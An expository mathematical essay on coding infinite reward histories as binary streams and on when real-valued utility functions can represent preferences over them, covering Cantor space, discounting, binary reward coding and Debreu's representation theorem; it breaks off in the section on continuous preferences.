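# Infinite reward streams as binary sequences and the limits of real-valued utility

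## Infinite histories written as 0s and 1s

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number so that outcomes can be compared by comparing their numbers. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists nearly always use real numbers, which include whole numbers, fractions and irrational numbers such as √2. When there are only a few outcomes, we can rank them and then number them in order. But if an agent acts forever, each outcome is an endless history. There are infinitely many of these histories, and it isn't obvious that there are enough real numbers for them all, let alone that the numbers can be assigned in the right order.

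Theorists simplify the problem by writing each history as an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s. There are enough real numbers to give every sequence its own label. But the usual way of scoring a sequence of rewards can give different sequences the same score, and some complete and consistent preferences have no real-valued utility.

### From steps to bits

At each step the agent picks an action, receives an observation, and perhaps receives a reward, a number that scores only that step. For now, we assume the reward is 1 if one arrives and 0 if none does. If b1 is the first step's reward, b2 the second's, and so on without end, then the sequence b1 b2 b3 ... is a *stream*, or a *history*. A reward at only the first step gives the stream 1000..., and a reward at every third step gives 001001001....

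*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), which tests a learning agent on small games, includes a maze of this kind. The agent moves left or right along a row of four cells. It earns 1 for reaching the third cell from the left and 0 otherwise. The observation is the same in every cell, so only the rewards give the agent new information.

Most records have more than two possible entries at each step, so each entry is coded as a block of bits. If a robot's sensor has four possible readings, "wall" can be 00, "floor" 01, "door" 10 and "person" 11. The record floor, floor, door, wall then becomes 01011000. Splitting the bits into pairs recovers the record, so different records never share a code. Blocks of m bits can code any finite set of symbols (a finite alphabet), as long as 2ᵐ, the number of different blocks, is at least the number of symbols. With three symbols and two-bit blocks, one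 of the four blocks never occurs, so some binary streams don't code any record.

Actions and rewards are also written as blocks of bits. In *A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation*, the tic-tac-toe agent uses 4 bits for its move, 18 for its observation and 3 for the reward, which can take values other than 0 and 1. This makes 25 bits per round. The 18 observation bits amount to two for each of the nine squares. Each square has three possible contents, so there are 19,683 possible observations. Fifteen bits would be enough to distinguish them, but an encoding doesn't have to be as short as possible to work.

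A stream holds only what reaches the agent, which raises a philosophical objection. In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, de Blanc (2009) defines utility on infinite sequences of perceptions and concedes that this may be the paper's most questionable assumption. De Blanc compares it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their family and friends instead of the family and friends themselves. The objection concerns what the bits stand for. They can also be read as describing the world itself, one fact per entry, without changing the mathematics of the sequences.

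### Prefixes and Cantor space

After n steps, the agent has only the first n entries of its stream, the *prefix* b1 b2 ... bn, and infinitely many continuations are still possible. For example, the streams that begin with 01 include 01000..., 01111... and 010101..., and the next entry determines whether the agent's stream begins with 010 or 011. Mathematicians call the set of all streams with a given prefix a cylinder set. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021), a thesis on agents that may draw on their entire past, uses these sets to define what an agent can know at a given time. At step n, it can know which cylinder set its history lies in, but nothing more specific.

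Prefixes also let us measure how close two streams are. If two streams agree on their first n entries and differ on the next, the distance between them is 2⁻ⁿ. Every stream is at distance 0 from itself. For example, 0000... and 1000... are at distance 1, the maximum, while 0000... and 0001000... are at distance 1/8. The set of all streams with this distance is called *Cantor space*, after the mathematician Georg Cantor. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) uses the same kind of space over any finite alphabet, with one symbol for each pair of an action and what the agent then perceives.

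The distance doesn't reflect how much reward comes later. A thousand 1s followed by 0s forever lies within 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of 1s forever, even though the first stream contains only a thousand rewards and the second contains infinitely many. So a preference that depends on the far future can treat two streams very differently even when they are very close in Cantor space.

### Why no list can hold every stream

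We can list all the prefixes in order of length: 0, 1, 00, 01, 10, 11, 000, .... Each prefix appears after finitely many entries. In 1891, Cantor published a proof that no list can contain every infinite stream.

Suppose someone offers a list s1, s2, s3, ... and says that every stream is on it. It might begin like this:

```
s1 = 0 0 0 0 ...
s2 = 1 1 1 1 ...
s3 = 0 1 0 1 ...
s4 = 1 0 0 1 ...
```

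The diagonal of the list consists of the first entry of s1, the second entry of s2, and so on, and it begins 0, 1, 0, 1. Changing every entry to its opposite gives a stream d that begins 1, 0, 1, 0. For every n, d differs from sn at the nth entry, so d is not on the list. Adding d at the top does not help, because the same construction applied to the longer list yields another missing stream.

Whole numbers therefore cannot give every stream its own label. Fractions cannot either, because they too fit into a single list. Real numbers can, because there are exactly as many of them as there are streams.

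There are exactly as many streams as real numbers. Each stream becomes a decimal when its entries are put after the point, so 0110... becomes 0.0110.... Different streams give different numbers, because a number has two decimal expansions only when one of them ends in 9s forever, and these decimals contain no 9s. Hence there are at least as many real numbers as streams. In the other direction, the function 1/(1 + 2⁻ˣ) sends each real number x to a different number between 0 and 1, and the binary digits of that number form a stream. Some numbers have two binary expansions (one half is both 0.1000... and 0.0111...), so we always use the one that does not end in 1s forever. Different real numbers then give different streams. By the Schröder–Bernstein theorem, if each of two sets can be mapped into the other so that different members go to different members, then some rule pairs the members of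 the two sets exactly.

Matching sizes is not enough, though. The pairing does not reflect anyone's preferences, so its labels are of little use for making decisions.

### Preferences, utilities and the discounted sum

A *preference order* is complete, meaning that for any two streams, the agent either prefers one or ranks them as tied. It is also transitive, meaning that if b is at least as good as c, and c is at least as good as d, then b is at least as good as d. A *utility function* assigns each stream a real number. It *represents* the preference order if one stream gets a higher number than another exactly when the agent prefers it, so tied streams get equal numbers.

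A utility function *separates* streams if it gives different streams different numbers. It can represent an agent's preference order without doing so. For example, an agent that cares only about the first step is indifferent between 1000... and 1111..., so a utility function that represents its order must give both the same number. A tie is a problem only when the agent is not indifferent between the tied streams.

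For reward streams the usual utility is the *discounted sum*. Pick a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1 and multiply a reward's weight by γ for each step of delay:

b1 + γb2 + γ²b3 + γ³b4 + ...

With γ = 0.9, a single reward at the first step is worth 1. Rewards at the second and third steps, but not the first, are worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so an agent with this utility prefers to wait for both. The main attraction of discounting is that even an endless stream of 1s has a finite value, 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 here. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* surveys plain totals, averages and discounted sums. It adopts discounting chiefly because the sum converges, but describes the choice among them as still unsettled. For some values of γ, different streams have the same value.

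### How probabilities on prefixes reach whole streams

An agent rarely knows which stream its choices will bring about. Its *policy* is the rule that picks its next action from everything seen so far, perhaps with some randomness. The policy and the environment together make some streams likelier than others. Cantor's argument shows that no list contains every stream, so we can't define these probabilities by going down a list and giving each stream its share.

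If a fair coin is flipped at every step, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, any particular prefix of length n has probability 2⁻ⁿ. A particular stream, such as 0000..., can be no more probable than any of its prefixes, so its probability is at most 1/2, at most 1/4, at most 1/8, and so on, which makes it 0. This holds for every stream, even though some stream is certain to occur. If an event has positive probability, adding up the probabilities of its individual streams therefore won't give the right value.

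We therefore assign probabilities to prefixes. The probability of a prefix must equal the sum of the probabilities of its two continuations, as 1/4 = 1/8 + 1/8 does for the coin. Probabilities that meet this condition extend in exactly one way to every set of streams that can be built from cylinder sets by taking complements and countable unions. For example, the event that the first head comes at an odd-numbered toss consists of the streams that begin with 1, 001, 00001 and so on. These sets do not overlap, so the probability of the event is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + ... = 2/3.

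*Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* obtains this from Carathéodory's extension theorem, a basic result in measure theory. It calculates the probability of a finite history by multiplying the probabilities that the environment produces each percept, given what came before, and that the policy picks each action. *Distributional Active Inference* (2026) gets the same result from step-by-step probabilities using the Ionescu-Tulcea theorem, which doesn't require the set of possible percepts to be finite.

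The *expected utility* of a policy is the average utility of the streams it may lead to, weighted by these probabilities. Suppose there are two levers and γ = 0.9. The left lever gives a reward of 1 with probability one half at every pull. The right lever gives 1 on the first pull, 0 on the second, and keeps alternating. Always pulling left yields the coin-flip probabilities, so each entry averages one half and the expected discounted sum is half of 10, or 5. Always pulling right leads with certainty to 101010..., whose discounted sum is 1/(1 − 0.81), about 5.26. Both policies give a reward half the time in the long run. The right lever has the higher expected utility because its rewards fall on the odd steps, and discounting gives each odd step more weight than the even step after it.

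Such calculations work despite the infinite tail because, after n steps, the remaining entries can add at most γⁿ/(1 − γ) to the discounted sum. At γ = 0.9, the first hundred entries therefore determine the value to within 0.0003, and a finite sum over prefixes can approximate the expectation to any desired accuracy. Other utilities need more care, but de Blanc observes that expected utility is guaranteed to converge if the utility is bounded, meaning that all its values lie between two fixed numbers.

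Wyeth and Hutter allow for environments that may stop by letting the continuations of a prefix have less total probability than the prefix itself. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies at that point. A life that ends has the same discounted reward sum as one that continues forever with reward 0, so an infinite stream with a tail of 0s can represent it.

### Reward and utility

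Rewards and utilities are both numbers that measure how well things go, but a reward applies to a single step and a utility to a whole history. The agent does not receive a utility at any particular moment. *Utility versus Reward function*, a post on the forum LessWrong, examines how far one can replace the other. They are interchangeable if the agent knows that it will act only a fixed number of times. One way to turn a utility into rewards is to give zero reward until the last step, then give the full utility as the reward.

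An endless history has no last step. Going from rewards to utility still works. Let the reward at each step depend on the prefix so far, write r for it, and suppose its size never exceeds some bound M. Then

U(b) = r(b1) + γr(b1b2) + γ²r(b1b2b3) + ...

is a utility function, and its size never exceeds M/(1 − γ). Every bounded discounted reward defines a bounded utility in this way.

The reverse fails. In the post's counterexample, an agent has two actions, 1 and 0, and the stream records its choices. The utility is 1 if the agent picks action 1 forever, and 0 if it ever picks action 0. To turn a utility into rewards, the post fixes a reference policy and computes the rewards from the expected utility of following it. If the reference policy always picks 0, that expected utility is 0 at every point, so all the rewards are 0 and don't favour picking 1 forever.

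This rules out only one way of constructing rewards, but a short argument rules out all the others if rewards are bounded. If every reward lies between −M and M and the discount factor is γ, two streams that agree for n steps can differ in total discounted reward by at most 2Mγⁿ/(1 − γ), which approaches 0 as n grows. But the stream of endless 1s and the stream of n 1s followed by 0s agree for n steps, and their utilities differ by 1 however large n is, so no bounded reward can reproduce these utilities.

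Unbounded rewards can give endless 1s a value of 1 and every stream containing a 0 a value of 0. A stream that opens with a 1 receives a reward of 1, and if its first 0 comes after n 1s, it then receives a penalty of γ⁻ⁿ. The discounted penalty is γⁿ × γ⁻ⁿ = 1, which cancels the opening reward. However, the penalties grow without limit as n increases, which is hardly what anyone means by a reward signal.

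Other work finds similar gaps under different restrictions. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's current situation or latest experience. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that there are orderings of trajectories that no Markov reward captures. In *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) show that if an agent's preferences are memoryless, utility consists of a reward for each transition and a factor that multiplies the utility of everything after it. An ordinary sum of rewards requires a stronger condition.

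This is a reason to start with preferences over histories and then ask whether rewards can express them, as *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* does. Wyeth and Hutter likewise treat the discounted sum as one utility among many. They allow any *continuous* utility, meaning one for which a long enough prefix of the history determines the value to any desired precision. The discounted sum is continuous, but the utility that assigns 1 to endless 1s and 0 to every other history is not, because a 0 could still follow any finite run of 1s.

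### Ranking and weighing

A utility function can do more than order streams, but only if the sizes of its values are meaningful. Suppose an agent ranks endless 1s above 1000..., and 1000... above endless 0s. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent that ranking, and so do their squares, 4, 1 and 0. Both sets of utilities lead to the same choices as long as each option guarantees a particular stream.

The agent now chooses between 1000... for sure and a fair coin toss between endless 1s and endless 0s. Under the first set of numbers, both options have expected utility 1, so the agent is indifferent. Under the second set, the coin toss has expected utility 2 and the sure option has 1, so the agent takes the coin toss. Economists call a utility *ordinal* when only the order of its numbers matters, so that any strictly increasing change of scale represents the same preferences, and *cardinal* when the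 gaps between the numbers matter too. An agent that maximises expected utility needs a cardinal utility, and the only changes of scale guaranteed to preserve all its choices are adding a constant and multiplying by a positive one.

Three questions about infinite reward streams follow. Can we assign a different real number to every stream? Can we assign real numbers that match the agent's ranking of the streams, whatever complete and transitive order that is? And can we assign them so that, among gambles over streams, the agent always prefers the one with the higher expected utility?

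## Turning graded rewards into bits

Many tasks have rewards between 0 and 1. A delivery robot might earn 1 for a parcel that arrives on time, 0.5 for one that arrives late and 0 for one that it loses. A block of bits can record such a reward, as the tic-tac-toe agent's three reward bits do, but those bits are only labels, so their sum is meaningless. If a stream of 0s and 1s is to replace a stream of graded rewards, each bit must itself be a reward, and the discounted sum of the bits must match that of the graded rewards.

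Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examines two ways to turn graded rewards into bits, in a chapter based on a paper with Joel Veness and others. One replaces each reward with a single bit, and the other sends the reward's binary digits one after another.

### One coin flip per reward

Suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1. We can replace each reward r the agent would receive with a bit that is 1 with probability r and 0 otherwise, so rewards of 0 and 1 stay the same. The bit's expected value is r × 1 + (1 − r) × 0 = r. If the reward is itself random, the bit's expected value is the average reward. For example, a lever that gives 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability produces a 1 with probability ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 = 0.5. Because expectations add, the expected discounted sum also stays the same, provided that replacing the rewards doesn't change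 what happens later.

Coding does change the spread of outcomes. If a lever always pays 1/2 and γ = 1/2, the discounted sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = 1, with certainty. After coding, the rewards are fair coin flips, and the discounted sum is uniformly distributed between 0 (all 0s) and 2 (all 1s). *Retimed Bellman Flows* (2026) uses this coin-flip process to test whether a learning algorithm recovers the whole distribution of returns. An algorithm that learned only the average couldn't distinguish the coin flips from the constant lever. An agent that maximises the expected discounted sum would also treat them the same, but a risk-averse agent would prefer the constant lever.

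Rewards in any other bounded range, say from a to b, must first be rescaled, so that a reward r becomes a 1 with probability (r − a)/(b − a). *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) similarly uses the rescaled reward as the probability of accepting a language model's response. Rescaling multiplies every reward by a positive number and adds a constant at each step. This doesn't change the ranking of policies on endless streams, but it may change the ranking if the agent can die. For example, when all rewards are −1 or 0, dying spares the agent further penalties, but after rescaling to 0 and 1, the agent loses future rewards by dying. Catt suggests either keeping the original endpoints as the two possible rewards or giving death a special reward.

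### When past rewards carry information

Coding rewards as bits changes both what the agent earns and what it can remember. The *value* of a history is the expected discounted sum of future rewards, given that history and the agent's policy. We would like a binary environment in which every coded history has the same value as the original. Catt proves that this is impossible in general, whatever fixed rule turns each reward into a bit and however the binary environment is built.

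The counterexample has three possible rewards, 0, 1/2 and 1, and only one possible observation. The first reward determines the chance of a reward at every later step, and the agent's actions make no difference:

| First reward | Chance of a 1 at each later step (otherwise 0) | Value of what follows | With γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/(1 − γ) | 10 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/(3(1 − γ)) | 6.67 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/(3(1 − γ)) | 3.33 |

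The three values are in the ratio 3:2:1. There are three first rewards but only two bits, so at least two of the rewards must be coded as the same bit, which makes their coded histories identical. A binary environment can give that history only one value, so it cannot match both of the original values.

The difficulty comes from the first reward, which has value in itself and also gives information about the future. The sizes of the later rewards don't contribute to it, because here they are all already 0 or 1.

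Catt leaves open whether binary rewards could approximate the right values. The same example limits how accurate the approximation can be with a single bit. Two of the values that have to share a history differ by at least 1/(3(1 − γ)), so any single number differs from at least one of them by at least 1/(6(1 − γ)), which is about 1.67 when γ = 0.9.

A random bit does no better. Suppose the three first rewards are equally likely and the agent sees only the bit. The expected value of what follows is 8.89 after a 0 and 4.44 after a 1, so the overall average is still 6.67, as before coding. But suppose the agent can switch, after the first step, to a lever that gives a reward of 1 half the time and so is worth 5. An agent that sees the graded reward switches only after a reward of 1, and averages (10 + 6.67 + 5)/3 = 7.22. An agent that sees only the bit switches whenever it is 1, which is sometimes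 a mistake, and averages (8.89 + 5)/2 = 6.94.

The agent would lose no information if the observation also contained the graded reward. But then the bit would serve only as a reward, and the agent would still learn from the graded reward in its unencoded form.

### When one bit is enough

Catt's positive theorem covers environments in which the probabilities of the next observation and reward may depend on all earlier observations and actions, but not on earlier rewards. The policy must ignore earlier rewards too. Under these conditions, there is a binary environment that gives every coded history exactly its original value, whatever rule turns the past rewards into bits.

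Catt's proof works backwards from a last time step, but a more direct argument works for the coin flip. The flip leaves the probabilities of the observations unchanged. Since neither the environment nor the policy depends on past rewards, replacing those rewards with bits doesn't affect which observations and actions follow. Every later step therefore has the same expected reward as before, which makes the expected discounted sum the same.

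The best-known environments of this kind are *Markov decision processes*, the standard model in reinforcement learning, which studies how agents learn from rewards. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the position of the pieces on a board. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and the chosen action, so earlier rewards make no difference. The theorem also covers processes in which these probabilities depend on the last k observations.

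Catt also includes partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent gets only hints about a hidden state. The theorem applies to them only if the rewards reveal nothing about the hidden state that the observations and actions don't already reveal. Without this condition, the theorem would cover the three-reward counterexample, which is a process of this kind. The hidden state there records which row of the table the agent is in, and the observation never changes.

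The condition on policies is restrictive because, as Catt concedes, a good policy would naturally depend on past rewards. Catt notes that most of the theory assumes policies don't depend on them because this makes the analysis easier. An agent that already knows its Markov decision process loses nothing under this condition, since it needs only the current state to choose well. In that case, an optimal policy for the original environment is also optimal for the coded one.

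An agent that is still learning can lose a lot when coin flips replace graded rewards. Suppose lever A always pays 0.5 and lever B always pays 0.2. The agent doesn't know this, so it pulls A until it gets a reward below 0.4 and then pulls B forever. This policy is sensible for graded rewards, since the agent never leaves A and earns a discounted sum of 5 at γ = 0.9. With coin flips, a single bit is too noisy for the policy. The agent leaves A at the first 0, which comes after two pulls on average, and its expected discounted sum falls to about 2.5.

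Better learners, such as Bayesian agents, can cope with the noise. A Bayesian agent gives each candidate environment a weight and adjusts the weights with new evidence. Catt shows that coding the weighted mixture as a whole gives the same result as coding each candidate and then mixing them. If the true environment is among the candidates, the agent's predictions of the bits still converge to the right probabilities.

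However, different candidates can have the same coded form. A lever that always gives 0.5 and a lever that gives 0 or 1 with equal chances both become a fair coin, so the agent can't tell them apart however much coded data it collects. Coding can also slow learning. If the agent knows that a lever's reward never varies, it can learn the exact value from one graded reward, while the average of 100 coin flips still has a standard error of about 0.05.

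### Sending a reward digit by digit

The other scheme keeps the information in each reward by using more time steps. It encodes each reward as a block of d binary digits, which the agent receives one per step as rewards of 0 or 1. During the block, the observation repeats and the agent's actions have no effect. Some rewards may need rounding to fit in d digits.

The agent adds up the digits, so it can rank rewards in the wrong order. In binary, 100 is four and 011 is three, so 100 should be the better reward. But without discounting, 100 is worth 1 + 0 + 0 = 1 and 011 is worth 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. Ordinary discounting doesn't necessarily fix this. With γ = 0.9, 100 is still worth 1 and 011 is worth 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71.

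Catt's simplest repair is to make each weight at most half the previous one, so that a 1 outweighs all the later digits of its block combined. With γ = 1/2, 100 is worth 1 and 011 is worth 3/4, matching the 4:3 ratio of the rewards they encode. A smaller γ preserves the order but distorts the gaps, which can change which gambles the agent takes. With γ = 0.4, for example, the two blocks are worth 1 and 0.56.

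Halving also makes the agent extremely short-sighted. With three digits per reward, a reward ten rounds away is 30 steps away, so it has about a billionth of the weight of an immediate reward.

The cleverer repair uses a separate discount within each block. The weights halve from digit to digit, but each new block starts from the weight that the original discounting gives to its round. If we count both from 0, digit m of block n has weight γⁿ × 2⁻ᵐ. With γ = 0.9 and three digits, the weights are

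1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.9, 0.45, 0.225, 0.81, ...

Now 100 and 011 are worth 1 and 3/4 in the first block, 0.9 and 0.675 in the second, and so on. The agent is as patient between rounds as it was before coding. The weights no longer fall steadily, since they jump from 0.25 to 0.9 when the second block begins. Catt calls this unfortunate, but the weights still have a finite sum (17.5 here), so every stream has a finite value.

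Encoding each reward as two binary digits resolves the three-reward counterexample. The rewards 0, 1/2 and 1 become 00, 01 and 10, so the three histories stay distinct. Weighting the first digit by 1 and the second by 1/2 recovers the original values.

The policy may now depend on past rewards, because it can decode them. Catt proves that every value is preserved exactly, provided that at the start of each block the policy depends only on the decoded history, so it cannot depend on the actions taken while waiting for digits. Catt admits that even this assumption may be quite strong, but found it hard to relax. The scheme also multiplies the number of time steps by d, so an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead covers fewer rounds.

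### Success labels in training

Developers who train AI systems with reinforcement learning often reduce a whole attempt at a task to one bit that records success or failure. If the task has a graded score, they need a rule for turning that score into a bit.

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) studies training that imitates successful attempts and discards the rest. When attempts are scored between 0 and 1, Russo's "faithful" rule labels each one a success with probability equal to its score. This is the same coin flip as before, made once for the whole attempt. The probability of success then equals the expected score, so any policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

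A more common rule is to call an attempt a success if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. The coin flip is equivalent to drawing a new threshold for every attempt, uniformly between 0 and 1, because a score of 0.3 exceeds such a threshold with probability 0.3. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses the same fact in another form, writing the expected reward as the average, over all thresholds from 0 to 1, of the probability of exceeding the threshold. A fixed threshold preserves only one of the probabilities in that average.

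They measured how much this hurts performance in a task where a model draws a box around an object in a photograph. The score is the overlap between the drawn box and the correct box, divided by the total area they cover. They trained models on the full score and on success labels with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. When the reward is binary, the full-score training objective reduces exactly to the success-label objective, so the comparison isolates the effect of the reward. The table gives the approximate share of images on which each model's box exceeded a given score.

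| Reward used in training | Above 0.5 | Above 0.75 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success if score exceeds 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Success if score exceeds 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| Full score | 0.78 | 0.63 | 0.39 |

Each success label works well up to its threshold but poorly above it, because a barely acceptable box and a nearly perfect one get the same reward. More attempts per image during training didn't fix the poor performance above the threshold.

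A fixed threshold can still be better than the coin flip for some purposes. Russo gives an example with 100 slot-machine arms. Ninety-nine average 0.5 but usually pay close to 0 or 1, and the last reliably pays around 0.9. With the coin flip, the good arm succeeds 90% of the time and the others 50%. With a threshold of 0.7, the good arm succeeds about 99% of the time and a typical other arm about 37%, so imitating successes moves the policy towards the good arm faster. But with a threshold of 0.99, the good arm succeeds only about 1.5% of the time and a typical other arm about 6%, so training favours the volatile arms and the average payoff falls.

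Success labels also provide no signal for further improvement once every attempt succeeds. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a policy that always gives the same correct answer has the same expected reward as one that gives many different correct answers.

The problem can appear before the policy is perfect. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyses an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem and skips the group if all of them succeed or all of them fail. At a 90% success rate, every attempt would succeed in about 43% of groups of eight, and the algorithm would skip those groups. Graded scores would usually still differ within such a group. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons from training, recommends graded rewards in general but considers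 binary ones adequate when the task is pass or fail and the model already succeeds sometimes.

Finer grades help only if the differences between them reflect real differences in quality. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines models that score other models' answers. One prompt, to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019, has several equally good answers. A leading scoring model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles there. Jack Sock, who did not, got −18.8, so a wrong answer outscored a correct one.

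They prove that coarser scores can be better even when the noise is too small to cause such errors. Suppose answers are either good or bad, and the noise is always less than half the gap between the two. A scoring model should give good answers clearly higher scores than bad ones and equally good answers nearly equal scores. The average of its success rates at these two tasks never exceeds 5/6 with raw scores, however large a difference one chooses to ignore, but reaches 1 with a threshold halfway between good and bad.

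In practice nobody knows where the threshold should be, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate how noisy each score is and group answers whose scores are too close to distinguish. On three benchmarks of instruction-following and mathematics, training on the grouped scores was never significantly worse than training on the raw scores, and was often much better.

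## Whether real numbers can separate and rank every stream

It is easy to give every stream a different real number, and the numbers can even follow a natural ranking called the *lexicographic order*. This order works like a dictionary. When two streams are compared, the one with the reward at the first step where they differ ranks higher. Later steps make no difference, so 1000... ranks above 0111....

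### A different number for every stream

The utility function

f(b) = 2(b1/3 + b2/9 + b3/27 + ...)

separates all streams and represents the lexicographic order. To prove this, take two different streams b and c that first differ at step n, where b has a 1 and c has a 0. The terms before step n are equal and cancel. Step n itself puts b ahead by 2/3ⁿ. Stream c catches up the most if all its later entries are 1 and all of b's are 0, and even then it gains only 2(1/3ⁿ⁺¹ + 1/3ⁿ⁺² + ...) = 1/3ⁿ. So f(b) exceeds f(c) by at least 2/3ⁿ − 1/3ⁿ = 1/3ⁿ, which is more than 0.

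Here are three values:

- f(1000...) = 2/3
- f(0111...) = 2(1/9 + 1/27 + 1/81 + ...) = 1/3
- f(101010...) = 2(1/3 + 1/27 + 1/243 + ...) = 3/4

The highest number goes to 101010..., then 1000..., then 0111..., as in the lexicographic order.

The function f uses powers of 3 because powers of 2 would give some different streams the same value. For example, b1/2 + b2/4 + b3/8 + ... equals 1/2 for both 1000... and 0111... . Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, avoids such ties by reading streams as the digits of numbers in a base greater than 2. In base 3, f(b) has a 2 wherever the stream has a 1, and a 0 elsewhere. Streams that start with 0 therefore have values of at most 1/3 and streams that start with 1 have values of at least 2/3, which leaves a gap between the two groups. There is a similar gap after every shared prefix, between the streams that continue with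 0 and those that continue with 1.

The function f is also continuous, since two streams that agree for the first n steps have values at most 1/3ⁿ apart. It is two-thirds of the discounted sum with γ = 1/3, so an agent with this utility is very impatient.

### Why "too many streams" is the wrong explanation

There are as many real numbers as streams, so the number of streams does not by itself rule out a real-valued utility. It is also possible to give every bundle of two goods a different real number, and Mandler builds sensible utility functions that do this, in which more of any good is always better. Mandler observes that economics textbooks often wrongly treat such an assignment as impossible when they explain why some preferences over two goods have no utility function.

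The construction puts every question of the form "Does the bundle contain at least r units of good j?", where r is a fraction, into one list. To compare two bundles, the agent goes down the list until the answers differ, and prefers the bundle with the "yes". Two different bundles always get different answers to at least one question, because there is a fraction between any two different amounts of a good. If we write 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", each bundle becomes a stream, and f turns that stream into a number.

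Any preference order with a real-valued utility can be written as a set of binary streams in lexicographic order by the same method. If r1, r2, r3, ... is a list of all the fractions, entry k of an alternative's stream is 1 if its utility is at least rk and 0 otherwise. When one alternative has a higher utility than another, its stream has a 1 wherever the other's does, and also at some entry where the other's has a 0. The lexicographic order of the streams therefore matches the original preference.

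### What an agent can check in finite time

A different worry comes up in the comments on *Save the princess*, a LessWrong post about giving a utility function to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. One commenter fears that, because a program can't read a whole infinite stream, any approximation would overlook infinitely large differences in utility between infinitely many futures. Another replies that the utility function could be designed so that finitely many entries are enough for any desired precision. The function f has this property. For example, the first 21 entries of a stream determine its value to within one ten-billionth.

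Comparing two streams exactly is harder. An agent that reads two different streams entry by entry will eventually find a difference, though it can't know in advance how long this will take. Reading can never show that two streams are identical, because after any number of matching entries the next two could still differ. No general method settles every case, but the agent may be able to prove that two streams are equal if it knows how they arise, for example if two levers both give a reward at every pull.

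The same difficulty arises when we ask whether a single stream contains a 1. Constructive mathematicians accept a statement of the form "A or B" only if there is a method for finding out which holds. They therefore don't accept that every stream either contains a 1 or consists entirely of 0s. *Linear Systems and Eigenvectors in Constructive Mathematics* (2026) gives the usual name for this statement, the limited principle of omniscience.

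Turning the streams into real numbers doesn't help. *On Generalized Ordered Sets* (2018) takes a stream, divides its successive entries by 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and adds up the results. The sum is 0 if the stream has no 1s and positive otherwise. So a method that could decide whether any real number is negative, zero or positive could also decide whether any stream contains a 1. According to *Real Hypercomputation and Continuity*, it is well known that a computer program can confirm that two real numbers differ whenever they do, but that no program can always decide whether two real numbers are equal.

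An actual computer also stores each utility with limited precision. Rounding f to three decimal places leaves only 1,001 possible values. Both 1000... and the stream with rewards at only the first and tenth steps get 0.667, because the tenth step adds only 0.00003. A 64-bit number has about 18 quintillion possible values, but however the programmer assigns them, infinitely many streams must share at least one. Mandler makes the same point about yes-or-no questions, since k of them can sort alternatives into at most 2ᵏ classes. Twenty questions can distinguish about a million classes, and no finite number can distinguish every stream.

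### Debreu's condition for a utility function

So far we have been free to choose the ranking. Now suppose the agent's preference order is given and the utilities have to match it. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, criticises finance textbooks on this point. One of them, by Fama and Miller, asserts that a utility function exists whenever preferences are complete and transitive, which Varma calls "totally false".

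A set D of streams is *order-dense* if, whenever the agent prefers b to c, D contains a stream d such that b is at least as good as d and d is at least as good as c. The stream d can be b or c itself. A preference order has a real-valued utility exactly when some countable set, meaning one whose members fit into a list, is order-dense. Economists usually credit this theorem to Gérard Debreu, who published it in 1954, although Mandler traces it to earlier work by Birkhoff and Cantor.

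The lexicographic order meets the condition. The streams that end in 0s forever are countable, since each one is determined by a finite prefix. If b ranks above c and they first differ at step n, the stream that matches b through step n and continues with 0s ranks above c and no higher than b.

Such a list is enough because we can build a utility from it. Let d1, d2, d3, ... be an order-dense list. Following Mandler's proof, we score each alternative against every member of the list, giving it 2 if it is better, 1 if it is tied and 0 if it is worse. For streams, we can define utility as the sum of these scores with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. If the agent prefers b to c, transitivity ensures that b scores at least as high as c against every member. The list also has at least one member d such that b is at least as good as d and d is at least as good as c. Streams b and c can't both tie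 with d, since then they would tie with each other. So b scores higher than c against d, and its utility is higher too.

Conversely, any real-valued utility u gives us an order-dense list. For every pair of fractions, choose one stream whose utility lies between them, if there is one. The chosen streams include a suitable one for b and c whenever some stream's utility lies strictly between u(c) and u(b). The remaining cases are jumps, where no stream has a utility between u(c) and u(b). Ouwehand (2010), in *A simple proof of Debreu's Gap Lemma*, notes that there can be only countably many jumps, because each contains a fraction. Jumps don't overlap, so these fractions are all different. We can therefore add a stream from the lower end of every jump and still have a list.

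### Continuous preferences always have a utility

Order-density is awkward to check directly, so economists usually assume continuity instead. A preference order on Cantor space is *continuous* if, whenever the agent prefers b to c, b and c have finite prefixes such that the agent prefers every stream beginning with b's prefix to every stream beginning with c's. The lexicographic order is continuous because the prefixes through the first position where b and c differ meet this condition.

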